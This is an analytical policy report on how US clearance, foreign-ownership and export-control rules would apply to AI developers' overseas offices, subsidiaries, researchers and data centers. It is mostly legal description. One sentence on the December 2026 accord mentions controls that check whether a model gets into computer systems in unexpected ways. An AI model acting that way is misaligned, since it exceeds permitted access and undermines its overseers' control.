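# How a US defense-style security regime would treat the overseas operations of AI developers

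## What the regime would cover and where AI developers operate

American companies that do classified work for the US government accept binding rules on their sites, their staff, their owners and what they send abroad. A defense-style security regime for AI would place rules of that kind on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main argument for it is theft by foreign states. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts and concluded that the few private labs at the frontier face state attackers whom no single company can hold off alone. (Some of the authors work for firms that sell security services to such labs, as the paper discloses.)

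No US defense-style security regime binds AI developers as a whole today. Parts of such a regime exist in law and others in voluntary agreements, but most of it has only been proposed. Nearly all of the debate is about laboratories in California, although the same companies employ researchers in Europe, sell through foreign subsidiaries and run models in data centers that other companies own.

### Four forms of presence abroad

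Sales and policy offices are the most common type of overseas operation. Their staff sell the company's products, support customers and talk to regulators. OpenAI opened its first foreign office in London in 2023 and its first Asian office in Tokyo in 2024. Anthropic has offices in London, Dublin and Tokyo, among other cities. Most people in such offices can do their jobs with the models that customers already use, so a security regime could place few restrictions on them.

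Overseas research teams are a harder case, because researchers need access to the things a security regime exists to protect. Google DeepMind is the extreme example because its headquarters are in London, where its founders started it in 2010, four years before Google bought it. A rule that kept frontier research inside the United States would cut Google off from the head office of its AI laboratory, while most other developers would lose a branch. Anthropic and OpenAI also employ researchers in London, and Anthropic has a research office in Zurich.

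A foreign subsidiary is a legal form and need not contain any research. OpenAI and Anthropic both contract with European customers through Irish companies. US export law treats an entity not organized under US law as a foreign person, even if an American parent owns every share. A file sent from the parent to its Irish or British subsidiary can therefore be an export, although it never leaves the company.

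Data centers abroad hold the hardware that developers use to train models or run them for customers. Many are partner-hosted, meaning a local company owns or operates the building. In the Stargate UAE project, announced in May 2025, the Emirati company G42 agreed to build a site in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and the US cloud company Oracle to operate. A developer can have a large data center in a country where it employs almost nobody, and it is just as common for one to have many staff in a country without such a site.

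A developer can have several of these in one city. In London, Google has a research team inside a British subsidiary, with sales and policy staff nearby. A rule aimed at any one of them may not affect the others.

### What there is to protect

Most accounts of what to protect start with model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without repeating the training. Because weights are files, a company can keep them in a few places and monitor them.

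Source code and training methods are harder to contain. Many engineers need access to the code every day, and much of the method, such as which data to use and which experiments failed, is knowledge that employees take with them when they leave. Most of the thefts on public record involve this kind of information. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article from before the July 2025 AI Action Plan, cites both a 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal messaging system that exposed details of system design, and the 2024 charges against a former Google employee over AI trade secrets.

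The same article argues that the greatest risk lies in models that a company has built but not released. These models are more advanced than anything on sale, and a thief could use them to speed up research or to train smaller, cheaper models on their outputs. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an article on how export rules apply to laboratory staff, points out that an unreleased model can also generate export-controlled information on demand. It therefore advises laboratories to log the model's inputs and outputs, since a record of who opened which file would miss such a leak. Evaluation results are also on the list for this reason. If a model can help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, testing that ability may reveal controlled information to the person who runs the test.

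Chips are the last item and the only one customs officers could count. A thief or rival government would want them for their computing capacity, but they matter here mainly because they determine where a developer can train and run its models.

A common yardstick for the security of model weights is the five-level scale that the research organization RAND published in 2024. Each level is defined by the attacker that a developer could probably stop. SL1 covers amateurs, SL2 covers professionals who attack whatever is easy, and SL3 adds criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 covers the ordinary operations of the leading state cyber services, and SL5 covers their top-priority, best-resourced operations. The scale rates protection regardless of location, so in principle a data center in Abu Dhabi could reach the same level as one in Texas. In practice this is doubtful for SL4 and SL5, because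 the host state may be one of the attackers those levels cover, and it has lawful ways into a building on its own soil that a foreign spy lacks.

### Three legal levers

Most people who speak of treating AI companies like defense contractors mean regulating them through contracts that give access to classified information. A company that wants such a contract needs a facility clearance, the government's finding that the company or site is eligible for classified access, and must then follow the NISPOM, the rulebook of the National Industrial Security Program. These duties apply to classified work, so a developer that runs a classified project for the Pentagon in one locked building must follow the NISPOM there but can go on training its commercial models next door as before. Most AI research is unclassified and privately staffed and funded, so clearance rules alone would not cover it, whether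 in London or San Francisco.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think that classifying AI research would be a classic prior restraint, a ban on speech before it occurs, which US courts rarely allow. They do find a precedent in the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about nuclear weapons even when a private person produces it. They also think the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. If they are right, the government could more easily restrict access to weights than stop researchers from sharing ideas and code, which are mostly what research teams abroad work with.

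Export law applies without a contract or classification, based on the item and who receives it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the EAR, the rulebook for items with both civilian and military uses, and the State Department runs the ITAR for military items. Both apply when a controlled item leaves the United States, when it moves from one foreign country to another (a reexport), and when somebody shows controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States (a deemed export). Export law can therefore reach all four forms of overseas presence, but which AI items count as controlled remains unsettled. As *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recounts, a US rule of January 2025 put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time. The government later rescinded the rule but kept the powers behind it, and in June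 2026 BIS used them in a letter that required Anthropic to seek a license before any foreign person could receive two of its models. Export law also leaves a gap, because it governs who may receive an item but sets few requirements for guards, locks or networks except through license conditions.

Ownership rules concern a company's shareholders and lenders, so they affect a research office in Zurich only indirectly. Before the government clears a contractor, the contractor must remove or mitigate any foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies, can also block foreign purchases of stakes in American companies or attach conditions to them. These rules matter more where a foreign investor in the developer also hosts its data center. They may also matter more now for Anthropic. The Business Times' *'Beyond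 our control'* notes that Anthropic's shares began public trading in November 2026 after the largest initial offering in history.

Suppose that a British researcher in London opens the weights of an unreleased American model. The contract rules do not apply, because nothing in the file is classified, and neither do the ownership rules. Only export law could forbid the act, and only if BIS has put those weights under control. Covering such a case would require widening export law or passing a new statute. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion about AI oversight in general. It concludes that the EAR, the Defense Production Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act could each provide some of the necessary authority, but that a robust licensing regime would almost certainly need new legislation.

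### What exists now

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, its central section gave several departments 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. A developer may submit a model for evaluation. If the model's hacking abilities pass a threshold that the government sets through a classified process, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. In earlier drafts, the period was 90 days. The order also expressly bars any interpretation that would authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*.

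It is still disputed how voluntary the framework is. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that the license requirement for Anthropic came ten days after the order, even though the company had given the government an early look at the model. For that reason, the firm considers staying out of the framework a serious risk. The framework had still not been made public when Conner (2026) published *The Many Open Questions* on October 13. His list of unsettled points includes whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer matters a good deal to the UK's AI Security Institute in London, which tests models before release by agreement with the companies.

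National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), also of June 2026, comes closer to a security regime. It directs the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to build partnerships with willing AI companies to secure the most advanced models. The help it lists includes assistance with personnel vetting, which Just Security highlights. It also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, as Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* reports. That threat works only on companies with federal contracts. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is addressed to officials including the secretaries of state, war and energy, but not the secretary of commerce, whose department sent Anthropic its letter about a week later.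 The offer of help and the use of export law therefore came from different parts of the government. Vetting help would be less useful abroad, since American agencies know far less about a researcher who has always lived in London than British agencies do.

On September 29, 2026, the president and six companies signed an accord that *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz) reports that the companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee to oversee the teams that run the controls, and that Trump called the accord morally binding. Days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent among its members, according to *Trump announces 'Super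 Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

The accord gained deadlines on December 3. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the White House's account of a meeting with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. They also aim to have a board committee review their compliance by the January date. The controls concern how the models behave, for instance whether a model gets into computer systems in unexpected ways. The published milestones do not address spies, foreign staff or foreign sites.

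Congress may act sooner on hardware than on laboratories. The Business Times reported on December 1 that lawmakers were negotiating to add three bills on advanced technology exports to a defense bill that must pass before the end of 2026. The proposals include closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports all three bills. He has also asked for the government to have the power to halt development of models too powerful to contain, which would go well beyond anything in the accord.

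### Proposals for a fuller regime

The most developed set of options comes from RAND. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American compliance regimes, in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts from government and industry. They arrived at four models, of which the first three are formal regimes and the last is organized self-regulation.

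| Model | What would create it | Whom it would bind | RAND's rating for security | RAND's rating for likely compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | An act of Congress and a new institute in the Commerce Department | Every developer of high-risk general-purpose models | High | High |
| Authorization for federal use | Federal procurement policy | Developers that choose to sell to the government | Medium | Medium |
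| Industry-led certification | An industry consortium | Developers that choose to join | Medium-low | Medium-low |
| Self-regulation with government help | No formal regime | Nobody | Low | Low |

Options lower in the table place less burden on industry. Mitch and colleagues say the choice depends on how dangerous one thinks the models will become, without recommending a single option. They hold that a belief in possible catastrophe may warrant government-led regimes and strict standards. Current US policy is closest to the bottom row. NSPM-11 offers much the same help with vetting that RAND lists there, and the accord adds outside auditors but no common certificate for them to award.

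RAND's summary of the four models does not mention foreign offices, subsidiaries or data centers, so their treatment here is inferred from the models' design. Government-enforced standards would apply to the developer, and so presumably to all its sites. They include in-person inspections and government penetration tests (authorized break-in attempts), and American inspectors would need the host country's consent to do either in London or Abu Dhabi. Authorization for federal use would apply to what the government buys, so a developer could meet it by serving federal customers from American sites and leaving its foreign sites as they are. The classified contract rules already work in roughly this way. Industry certification would be the easiest to apply abroad, because companies can bind their own subsidiaries by contract, but it has little force against a member that would rather leave than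 comply.

*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, Just Security, November 30, 2026) argues that Washington must treat the security of frontier laboratories as a national security responsibility rather than a business decision left to the companies. A president who accepted this would soon have to decide whether that responsibility extends to Google DeepMind's researchers in London, who work under British law and whom the British government has its own reasons to protect.

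The wider literature contains little on operations abroad. None of Gekker and colleagues' top ten priorities is specific to them, although some, such as tamper-resistant hardware for weights, would be useful anywhere. The Cipher Brief article, however, notes that export rules proposed earlier would have required companies to secure the models they store or train overseas, and it urges the administration to work out similar requirements with industry. The January 2025 rule on model weights is gone, and neither the June order's voluntary framework nor the September accord sets a binding security standard for weights that an American developer keeps abroad.

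## Facility clearances and foreign subsidiaries

The NISPOM is the closest thing to a ready-made security standard for a developer's sites, but a developer cannot volunteer for it. eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), with amendments up to July 2026, does not allow a company to apply for its own facility clearance. A government agency with classified work to assign, or a contractor that already holds a clearance, must sponsor the company. A developer without a customer for classified work therefore cannot get a clearance, however good its guards and networks are.

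### The eligibility test

Once a company has a sponsor, the security agency in charge checks it against a list of criteria in section 117.9. For Pentagon work, that agency is the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA). The company must need classified information to meet a legitimate US or foreign government requirement. It must exist under the laws of the United States, a state, the District of Columbia, an organized US territory or a recognized tribe. It must also be located in the United States or its territories.

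Three officials also need personal clearances: the senior manager with final authority over the site, the facility security officer, and the head of the insider threat program. All three should be US citizens, except in exceptional circumstances. The company needs a record of lawful dealing and enough cleared employees to manage its security. It must not be under foreign ownership, control or influence to a degree that would make a clearance inconsistent with the national interest.

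A subsidiary incorporated abroad fails this test however well it protects its secrets. For example, an Irish subsidiary that sells to a developer's European customers is incorporated and located in Ireland, so it fails the conditions on incorporation and location. The NISPOM provides limited clearances for single contracts, including one for companies with unmitigated foreign ownership, but these have the same two conditions.

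The way DCSA enforces the rules helps explain the condition on location. Its inspectors may arrive unannounced and examine every area and container that the contractor controls, which they have no right to do in Dublin. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026), a report by the audit office of Congress, counts over 4,600 DCSA security reviews in fiscal 2025 and more than 800 documented violations. A company that passes may see classified information, but it needs a separate approval of its safes, rooms and systems to keep any on its premises.

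### Parents, subsidiaries and branches

DCSA processes a parent and its subsidiary for clearance separately, even when both are American, so one company's clearance does not cover the other. A developer can therefore keep the cleared part of its business small by placing its classified contracts in a US subsidiary. DCSA then decides whether the parent needs a clearance too. If so, the parent's clearance must be at least as high as the subsidiary's.

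If it does not, the subsidiary's board can formally exclude the parent by adopting a resolution, in wording that the NISPOM supplies, that the parent "will not require, will not have, and can be effectively and formally excluded from" classified information. The resolution must also state that the parent is in no position to harm the subsidiary's performance of classified contracts. A frontier developer might find this assurance hard to give, because the subsidiary would be supplying a model that the parent trains, updates and can withdraw. DCSA could reasonably conclude that a parent with so much influence needs its own clearance.

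Foreign subsidiaries lower down the chart normally need no such resolution, because they own no part of the cleared company and have no say in running it. They get no access, but they don't rule out a clearance for the American company above them. BAE Systems, Inc., the US arm of the British defense group BAE Systems plc, is one of the Pentagon's ten largest prime contractors and has major operations in Britain and Sweden, according to BAE Systems' *Outside Directors*.

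A developer could also open a branch office, which is a second location of the same legal entity. A London branch of a Delaware company meets the condition on incorporation but not the one on location. A joint venture has to be a legal entity that meets the same conditions, so one registered in Abu Dhabi by a developer and an Emirati partner would also fail.

### Cleared Americans at foreign sites

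A cleared employee can work abroad even though the foreign office cannot hold a clearance. Section 117.19 allows contractor staff overseas to see classified information while they work on a specified classified contract for the United States, NATO or a foreign government, but finding a place to keep that information is difficult.

US rules published in the eCFR prohibit storing classified information at any location abroad that the US government does not control, including the foreign divisions and subsidiaries of American companies. An American engineer with a Secret clearance who moves to her company's London office to support a Pentagon contract therefore may not store classified documents there. The company must brief her on handling classified information overseas before she leaves, and her documents must travel through US government channels to an embassy or a military organization.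 She may store them at that site in a locked container if its senior security official agrees in writing. She may take them out when the work requires it, but the official must first check that she has an export authorization or other written approval. She must also sign a receipt and keep the documents at the government site outside working hours.

The rule that classified material abroad must stay at sites under US government control would also apply to a model that a developer had adapted on classified data. The developer could run the model on an American base or in an American embassy, but not in a rented data center nearby, even if that data center reached SL5, the highest security level on RAND's scale.

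A foreign subsidiary can possess American classified information only if the US government passes it to the host government, which then releases it to the subsidiary under the agreements by which allies recognize each other's clearances. Host-country law then governs who sees it there. An employee of the American parent who visits on a contract involving this information gets access from the subsidiary under the host's rules, even though her company owns the subsidiary.

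### Researchers who are not US citizens

Citizenship matters more under the NISPOM than under export law. Export rules generally treat a US permanent resident like a citizen, but the NISPOM treats anyone who is not a US citizen or national as a foreign national. A Canadian researcher with a green card therefore cannot get an ordinary clearance, even after ten years in the United States.

A non-citizen employee might get a limited access authorization under section 117.10. Her employer would have to show that she has unique or unusual skills, that a specific government contract urgently needs them, and that no cleared or clearable US citizen is readily available. A senior official at the contracting agency must approve the request. The authorization can go no higher than Secret, and it covers only information that the government has found releasable to her country of citizenship. It also excludes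 intelligence, communications security material and nuclear weapons data. She could not start work on a temporary clearance while investigators finish their checks, as citizens often can.

The rulebook requires contractors to make every effort to keep non-citizens out of jobs that may require classified access, and it allows them such access only in "rare circumstances." AI developers could argue that their field meets this test better than most, since few people anywhere know how to train a frontier model. That argument would work for a handful of specialists, each tied to a named contract, but not for a whole research department.

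The authorization is practically useless for researchers abroad. Section 117.19 prohibits contractors from assigning a non-citizen outside the United States to a program that involves classified access. In addition, a contractor may request access only for its own employees and consultants, and a researcher in London usually works for the British subsidiary. The American parent would have to hire her and bring her to the United States before she could use an authorization.

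### Foreign ownership and its remedies

Section 117.11 governs foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI). A US company is under FOCI when a foreign interest has the power to direct or decide its affairs in a way that could expose classified information or harm its work on a classified contract. This applies even if a foreign government has not used this power but could do so later, through shares, contracts or influence over who joins the board.

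The company reports its foreign ties on a standard form, the SF 328, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) weighs the answers together. The eCFR section lists eight factors, including any record of espionage against American targets, the company's compliance with US law, and past penalties for transferring technology without permission. DCSA also considers how sensitive the information is and what security agreements the US has with the foreign country. It traces the foreign stake up to the ultimate parent and checks whether a foreign government owns or controls any part of it. The last factor is any other sign of foreign control. The eCFR section doesn't set a percentage of foreign shares at which foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) begins.

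When the problem is ownership, DCSA can choose from a ladder of remedies, which take more away from the foreign owner at each step.

| Remedy | Typical case | What the owner keeps | What the owner gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | A shareholder with too few votes to elect a director and no right to a board seat | Its shares and votes | Access to classified information |
| Security control agreement | A shareholder with a right to a board seat but no control | The seat and a voice in the business | Access to classified information; at least one cleared American joins the board as an outside director |
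| Special security agreement | An owner that effectively controls the company | Board representation and a direct voice in management | A board majority and unauthorized access to classified information |
| Proxy agreement | A controlling owner whose US company needs unrestricted eligibility | Legal title, profits and, if agreed, a veto over major steps such as a merger or the sale of the business | Its voting rights, which pass to cleared Americans |
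| Voting trust | The same | Profits and the same possible vetoes | Its voting rights and legal title to the shares |

The arrangements in the bottom two rows give the US company the freest access to secrets. Under a special security agreement, the government must find that access is consistent with national security before the company can see Top Secret material, intelligence from protected sources, nuclear weapons data and a few other categories, although some allied owners are exempt. A company with proxy holders or trustees can avoid this requirement because its owner no longer controls the votes. The proxy holders or trustees must be US citizens who live in the country and have had no earlier involvement with the company or its owner.

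BAE Systems, Inc. operates under a special security agreement. Only two of its ten directors, the group's chief executive and finance chief, come from the British parent. Three are the American company's own executives, and the other five are outside directors, including a former CIA director and a former chief of naval operations. According to BAE Systems' *Annual Report 2025* (2026), these five must first serve what they believe to be the US national security interest, and then the interests of the company and its shareholders where the two are compatible. Group policies apply to the American business except where they conflict with the agreement or US national security. The US chief executive informs the parent's board about its American customers as far as national security allows.

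A British owner has thus accepted that it cannot fully direct, or even fully see into, a business with $18.6 billion in sales in 2025. In return, the US company can work on some of the country's most sensitive programs, according to BAE Systems' *United States Suppliers*. The British government also holds a special share in the parent, which keeps the group under British control, but the US government evidently does not regard this as a bar to such work.

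Such arrangements are fairly common. Holland & Knight (2022), a law firm, cited a DCSA figure of more than 600 facilities under mitigation and described a shift toward terms tailored to each company. Besides the agreement itself, companies under the four stronger remedies need a technology control plan, which sets out how they will keep non-citizens from accessing information they aren't authorized to see. DCSA may also require a plan for separating the company's networks from its foreign owner's, and it generally forbids the company and its owner to share an address. The network plan would be especially awkward for an AI company, because its researchers normally share code and computing clusters across sites.

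### Foreign investors in American developers

Rules on foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI) were designed for American contractors with foreign parents. Most frontier developers are instead American parents with foreign subsidiaries, so a reviewer would learn more from their list of shareholders than from their offices abroad.

The obvious cases are Gulf state funds such as MGX, an Abu Dhabi-backed investment company that bought into OpenAI in 2024, and the Qatar Investment Authority, which joined Anthropic's September 2025 funding round. Because a government backs these funds, even a small stake makes the factor on state ownership relevant. If the fund has no board seat and too few votes to win one, a board resolution may still be enough. The developer would name the fund, describe its shares, certify that the fund can be kept away from classified information, and repeat the certification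 every year. If the fund had a right to a board seat, the developer would need a stricter arrangement, a security control agreement.

A developer's foreign contracts could be a bigger obstacle to clearance than foreign shareholdings, and would matter far more than a passive 3 percent stake. A Gulf state might own part of a developer through one company and host its computing capacity through another. DCSA considers such ties together, and it has separate measures for influence that does not come from ownership. It can ask a company to change or end contracts and loans with foreign interests, reduce its foreign income, or split off the part that does classified work. A developer that depended on capacity in Abu Dhabi might have to rewrite its lease before it could get a clearance.

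Once a developer is listed on a stock market, a foreign fund can buy its shares without asking the company. The company may first learn of a large position from a public filing, which securities law requires when an investor acquires more than 5 percent of a voting class. After a significant change in ownership, the company must submit a new SF 328, and DCSA can demand stronger measures. If the company and DCSA cannot agree on them, DCSA invalidates the clearance. The company cannot then take on new classified contracts, although it can finish existing ones if the customer agrees.

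### A US parent with its research in London

The tests are easiest to follow in a single hypothetical case. A Delaware company with headquarters in California wholly owns a British company in London, where most of its researchers are developing its next model. The Pentagon wants to use the model for classified planning. The closest real example is Google DeepMind, although Google also has large research teams in the United States.

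The American parent would formally meet the sponsorship and need requirements, because the Pentagon can sponsor it and it would hold the contract. But the people best able to adapt the model are in London, at a company that cannot be sponsored successfully.

The parent meets the requirements to be incorporated and located in the United States. The British subsidiary meets neither, and reincorporating it in Delaware would satisfy only the first, since its staff would still be in London.

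The American parent company can appoint American security officials without much trouble, but the group's chief scientist is a harder case. If she is British, works in London and decides how the company builds its models, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency may count her among the parent's key managers. She cannot hold an ordinary clearance, so the board would have to pass a resolution excluding her from access to classified information and stating that she cannot harm the performance of the classified contract. That statement is doubtful if she decides what goes into the model. The company might have to give an American executive full authority over the version it supplies to the Pentagon.

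The parent would probably pass a review for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI), perhaps on condition that it separate its classified team from London. It has no foreign owner. The NISPOM defines any company organized under foreign law as a foreign interest, which includes the parent's own subsidiary, but the parent controls that subsidiary, and a wholly owned company has no obvious power to direct its owner. A reviewer could still object, under the catch-all factor, that the parent depends on a foreign company for its only important product.

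An American citizen employed by the parent and posted to London could get a clearance and read classified documents at the US embassy. Her British colleagues could not get access there under the NISPOM. The London office could store classified information only if the British government had received it first and passed it on.

The parent company therefore gets its clearance, and the subsidiary stays outside it. The London office trains the model and sends a copy of the weights to California, where American staff adapt it in a secure building. If they use classified data, the adapted weights may become classified, and the staff cannot share those weights or the classified lessons from using them with the researchers who built the original. The London office continues its own work as before and remains just as exposed to spies, because the clearance places no duties on the office where an intruder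 would find the newest model.

### If the rules covered unclassified weights

The Pentagon has already proposed extending the system's ownership rules to unclassified work. A draft regulation of May 7, 2026 would require many more contractors to disclose their owners and foreign ties to DCSA and to mitigate FOCI where necessary, according to Covington's *Proposed Rule Issued to Implement Expanded FOCI Disclosure and Risk Mitigation Requirements* (2026). It would apply to contracts worth more than $5 million, according to Debevoise's *DoD Proposes New DFARS Rule Expanding Beneficial Ownership and FOCI Reviews* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *DOD Proposes Rule Requiring Ownership and Control Disclosures for Most Awards* notes that companies would have 90 days to put mitigation in place after DCSA identified a risk.

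Public comments on the draft closed on July 6. Inside Government Contracts' *Congress Considers Further FOCI Reforms as DoW Moves to Expand Disclosure Requirements* (2026) reports that Senators Elizabeth Warren and Chuck Grassley want to lower the threshold to $500,000. AI developers do business well above either figure. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. It is less clear how far the draft would apply to them, because it generally excludes commercial products and services unless a senior official decides the risk warrants a review.

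The draft would strain DCSA, the agency that has to apply it. The law firm Pillsbury cites an estimate that it would affect more than 37,000 entities, a nearly 20-fold expansion. DCSA's *Section 847 Expanding FOCI* (2024) projected that the agency's counterintelligence staff would go from reviewing about 200 companies a year to 4,300, and from 10 analysts to 80. Each analyst would handle more than twice as many cases and have 12 days for each review instead of 25. A new regime for AI developers would add few companies to that total, but they would be unusually complicated.

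The draft concerns who owns a contractor and would not restrict where a developer keeps its weights or which of its employees may use them. Extending the rest of the NISPOM to unclassified weights would probably take an act of Congress, because the government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, or that others produce for it. Weights that a company trains with its own money and data normally meet none of these conditions. Nuclear weapons data is the main exception to these limits on classification.

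If Congress copied the rules unchanged, the London subsidiary could no longer keep the weights that its own staff had trained. The storage rule would also prevent a developer from serving even ordinary customers from a foreign data center outside US government control, because running a model requires placing its weights on the servers there. Under the citizenship rules, every non-citizen who worked with the weights, in California as well as London, would need an authorization designed for rare cases. Ownership reviews would apply to every developer, including those that had never sought a classified contract.

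Congress would also have to define access. The NISPOM defines it as the ability and opportunity to gain knowledge of classified information, which is clear enough for a document. For a model, it could mean copying the weights, changing them, or just sending the model questions from another country. If access meant only copying or changing the weights, staff in London could keep testing models that ran on servers in Texas, but researchers there could not do the training work the company employs them to do.

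A law written for AI might keep the inspections and insider-threat programs but drop the requirement that every site be in the United States. It would then need a way to approve a laboratory in London or a data center in Abu Dhabi. The NISPOM has no procedure for this, because it leaves foreign governments to clear their own companies.

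## Export rules for research teams in allied countries

When a research team split between San Francisco and London shares code, experiment results or model weights, each exchange may be an export under the EAR, the Commerce Department's rules for dual-use items. *Part 734* applies the EAR to every item in the United States and every item of US origin anywhere in the world, apart from a list of exclusions. A license is needed only if another part of the EAR requires one, usually for particular items, countries or users. Most commercial software is subject to the EAR but can go to Britain without a license.

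The Export Administration Regulations don't cover published information or the results of fundamental research, which broadly means research that scientists intend to publish. So a London team could work with an American one on a conference paper or an openly released model without asking the Bureau of Industry and Security for permission. But frontier developers keep their most valuable methods secret, so these exclusions cover little of the work that a security regime would protect.

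### One file, from San Francisco to London

Suppose an engineer at an AI company in San Francisco writes a document that explains how to train the company's next model. Suppose also that BIS has listed this kind of technology and requires a license to send it to most countries, but not to Britain. No such listing exists today, but assuming one makes the rules easier to understand.

An engineer who shows a document describing a controlled method to a Brazilian colleague on a US work visa is making a deemed export to Brazil and needs a license. Explaining the method aloud would also be a deemed export, because the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) counts conversation and visual inspection as ways of releasing technology. The rule covers technology and source code but not object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer runs. BIS treats the export as going to the recipient's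 most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

The engineer then emails the document to the London office. Because the file leaves the United States, the email is an export to the United Kingdom, and would be even if the recipient were American. Under the assumed listing, he needs no license to send it.

The exemption for encrypted technology would help developers store model weights abroad but would do little for research there. Sending or storing unclassified technology is not an export if the company encrypts it from end to end to a set standard and does not deliberately store it in a country under a US arms embargo. A developer could therefore keep an encrypted backup of its weights in London. But anyone who hands over the key needs a license if they know it will give access to a person for whom a license is required, and researchers normally have to decrypt weights before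 they can train or run a model.

When a British researcher in London opens the document, there is no further legal effect, but when a colleague from a third country opens it, the release is a deemed reexport to that colleague's country. Section 734.20 exempts many such releases, provided the London company was allowed to receive the document. One exemption covers staff whose home country could have received the document without a license. Another covers regular employees who are nationals only of close partner countries, including France, Germany and Japan, as long as they read it in one of those countries or in the United States.

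A Brazilian researcher in London would need a third exemption, which has more conditions. Her company must have procedures to keep the technology from reaching unauthorized recipients, and she must read the document in the United States or a country where the company operates. She must also either hold a British security clearance or pass the company's own screening, unless the company already follows a British arrangement for the equivalent ITAR rule. Under the screening option, she signs a nondisclosure agreement and the company checks her for "substantive contacts" with arms-embargoed countries, which include China and Russia. The company must keep the records for five years or for as long as she works there, whichever is longer, and show them to BIS on request.

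Substantive contacts include regular travel to such a country, a home or salary there, business relationships, and recent or continuing contact with its nationals. Nationality alone does not bar anyone, but BIS presumes an employee with such contacts poses a risk unless it decides otherwise. Read literally, the test would cover almost anyone in AI research who keeps in touch with Chinese colleagues. Just Security cites a finding that 38 percent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences, including NeurIPS 2024, took their first degree in China. A developer would need guidance from BIS on how much contact triggers this presumption.

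These exemptions cover releases by the company abroad. If the same Brazilian researcher joined the San Francisco office and her American colleagues showed her the document, they would make a deemed export, and the definition of a deemed export has no matching exemption based on screening. The developer might therefore find it easier to give her the file in London than in California. Carrying it home from London to São Paulo on her laptop would be a reexport to Brazil and would need a license. If the London office gave the file to an outside contractor in Britain, that would be an in-country transfer, a change of user within one foreign country, and BIS can also require a license for that.

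### When new work stays under US jurisdiction

The London team now uses the document to develop a better training method. Under section 770.3 of the EAR, American technology keeps its US origin when people abroad redraw it, consult it or mix it with their own. The new method can therefore fall under the EAR even though nobody in the United States worked on it, unless the American share is small enough.

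To measure that share, the company divides the market value of the controlled American content by the market value of the new method. Content counts as controlled only if it would need a license for the destination country. The method falls outside the EAR if the share is 25 percent or less, or 10 percent or less for a few embargoed countries such as Iran. If the method is worth $40 million and the American document accounts for $8 million of that, the share is 20 percent. The London company could then send the method to Brazil without a license, but the method would still be under the EAR if it went to Iran. For a country that could receive the American document without a license, the share would be zero.

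The arithmetic is simple, but the values are hard to set because nobody sells unreleased training methods. Where no market price exists, BIS accepts another reliable valuation method, but not an artificially low price between a parent and its subsidiary. Before relying on the exemption for technology, the company must file a one-time report explaining its valuation, and it can proceed if BIS has not contacted it within 30 days. This process works adequately for a finished product, but a training method changes every week, and the American share may change with it.

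If the team uses the American method to train a new model in London, how the export rules treat it may depend on whether its weights are software or technology. Technology used to design or produce foreign-made software does not count as part of that software. Foreign technology faces a broader test that includes anything "drawn from" American technology. BIS listed weights as technology in January 2025 but has since deleted that entry, and no rule now settles the question.

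The Export Administration Regulations cover everything in the United States, whatever its origin, so a file written entirely in London comes under US jurisdiction when the team saves it to a server in Oregon. Sending it back to London is an export. Most such exports need no license today, but a developer that keeps all its code in one American repository gives the Bureau of Industry and Security authority over British work that might have stayed outside US jurisdiction in a London repository.

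### The status of weights and other AI assets

The January 2025 rule on model weights created a control list entry, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. A related provision covered weights produced abroad on chips subject to the EAR, including weights that were later fine-tuned. Most frontier models depend on such chips, so US law could have applied even to a model that a British company trained from scratch. The rule also had an exception for companies based in close partner countries, so most transfers to a London office would probably not have needed a license.

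BIS never enforced the entry on model weights. Compliance was due on May 15, 2025, but shortly before then BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The announcement did not repeal the rule. GAO found in May 2026 that the announcement was not a final agency action, and Commerce confirmed that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations.

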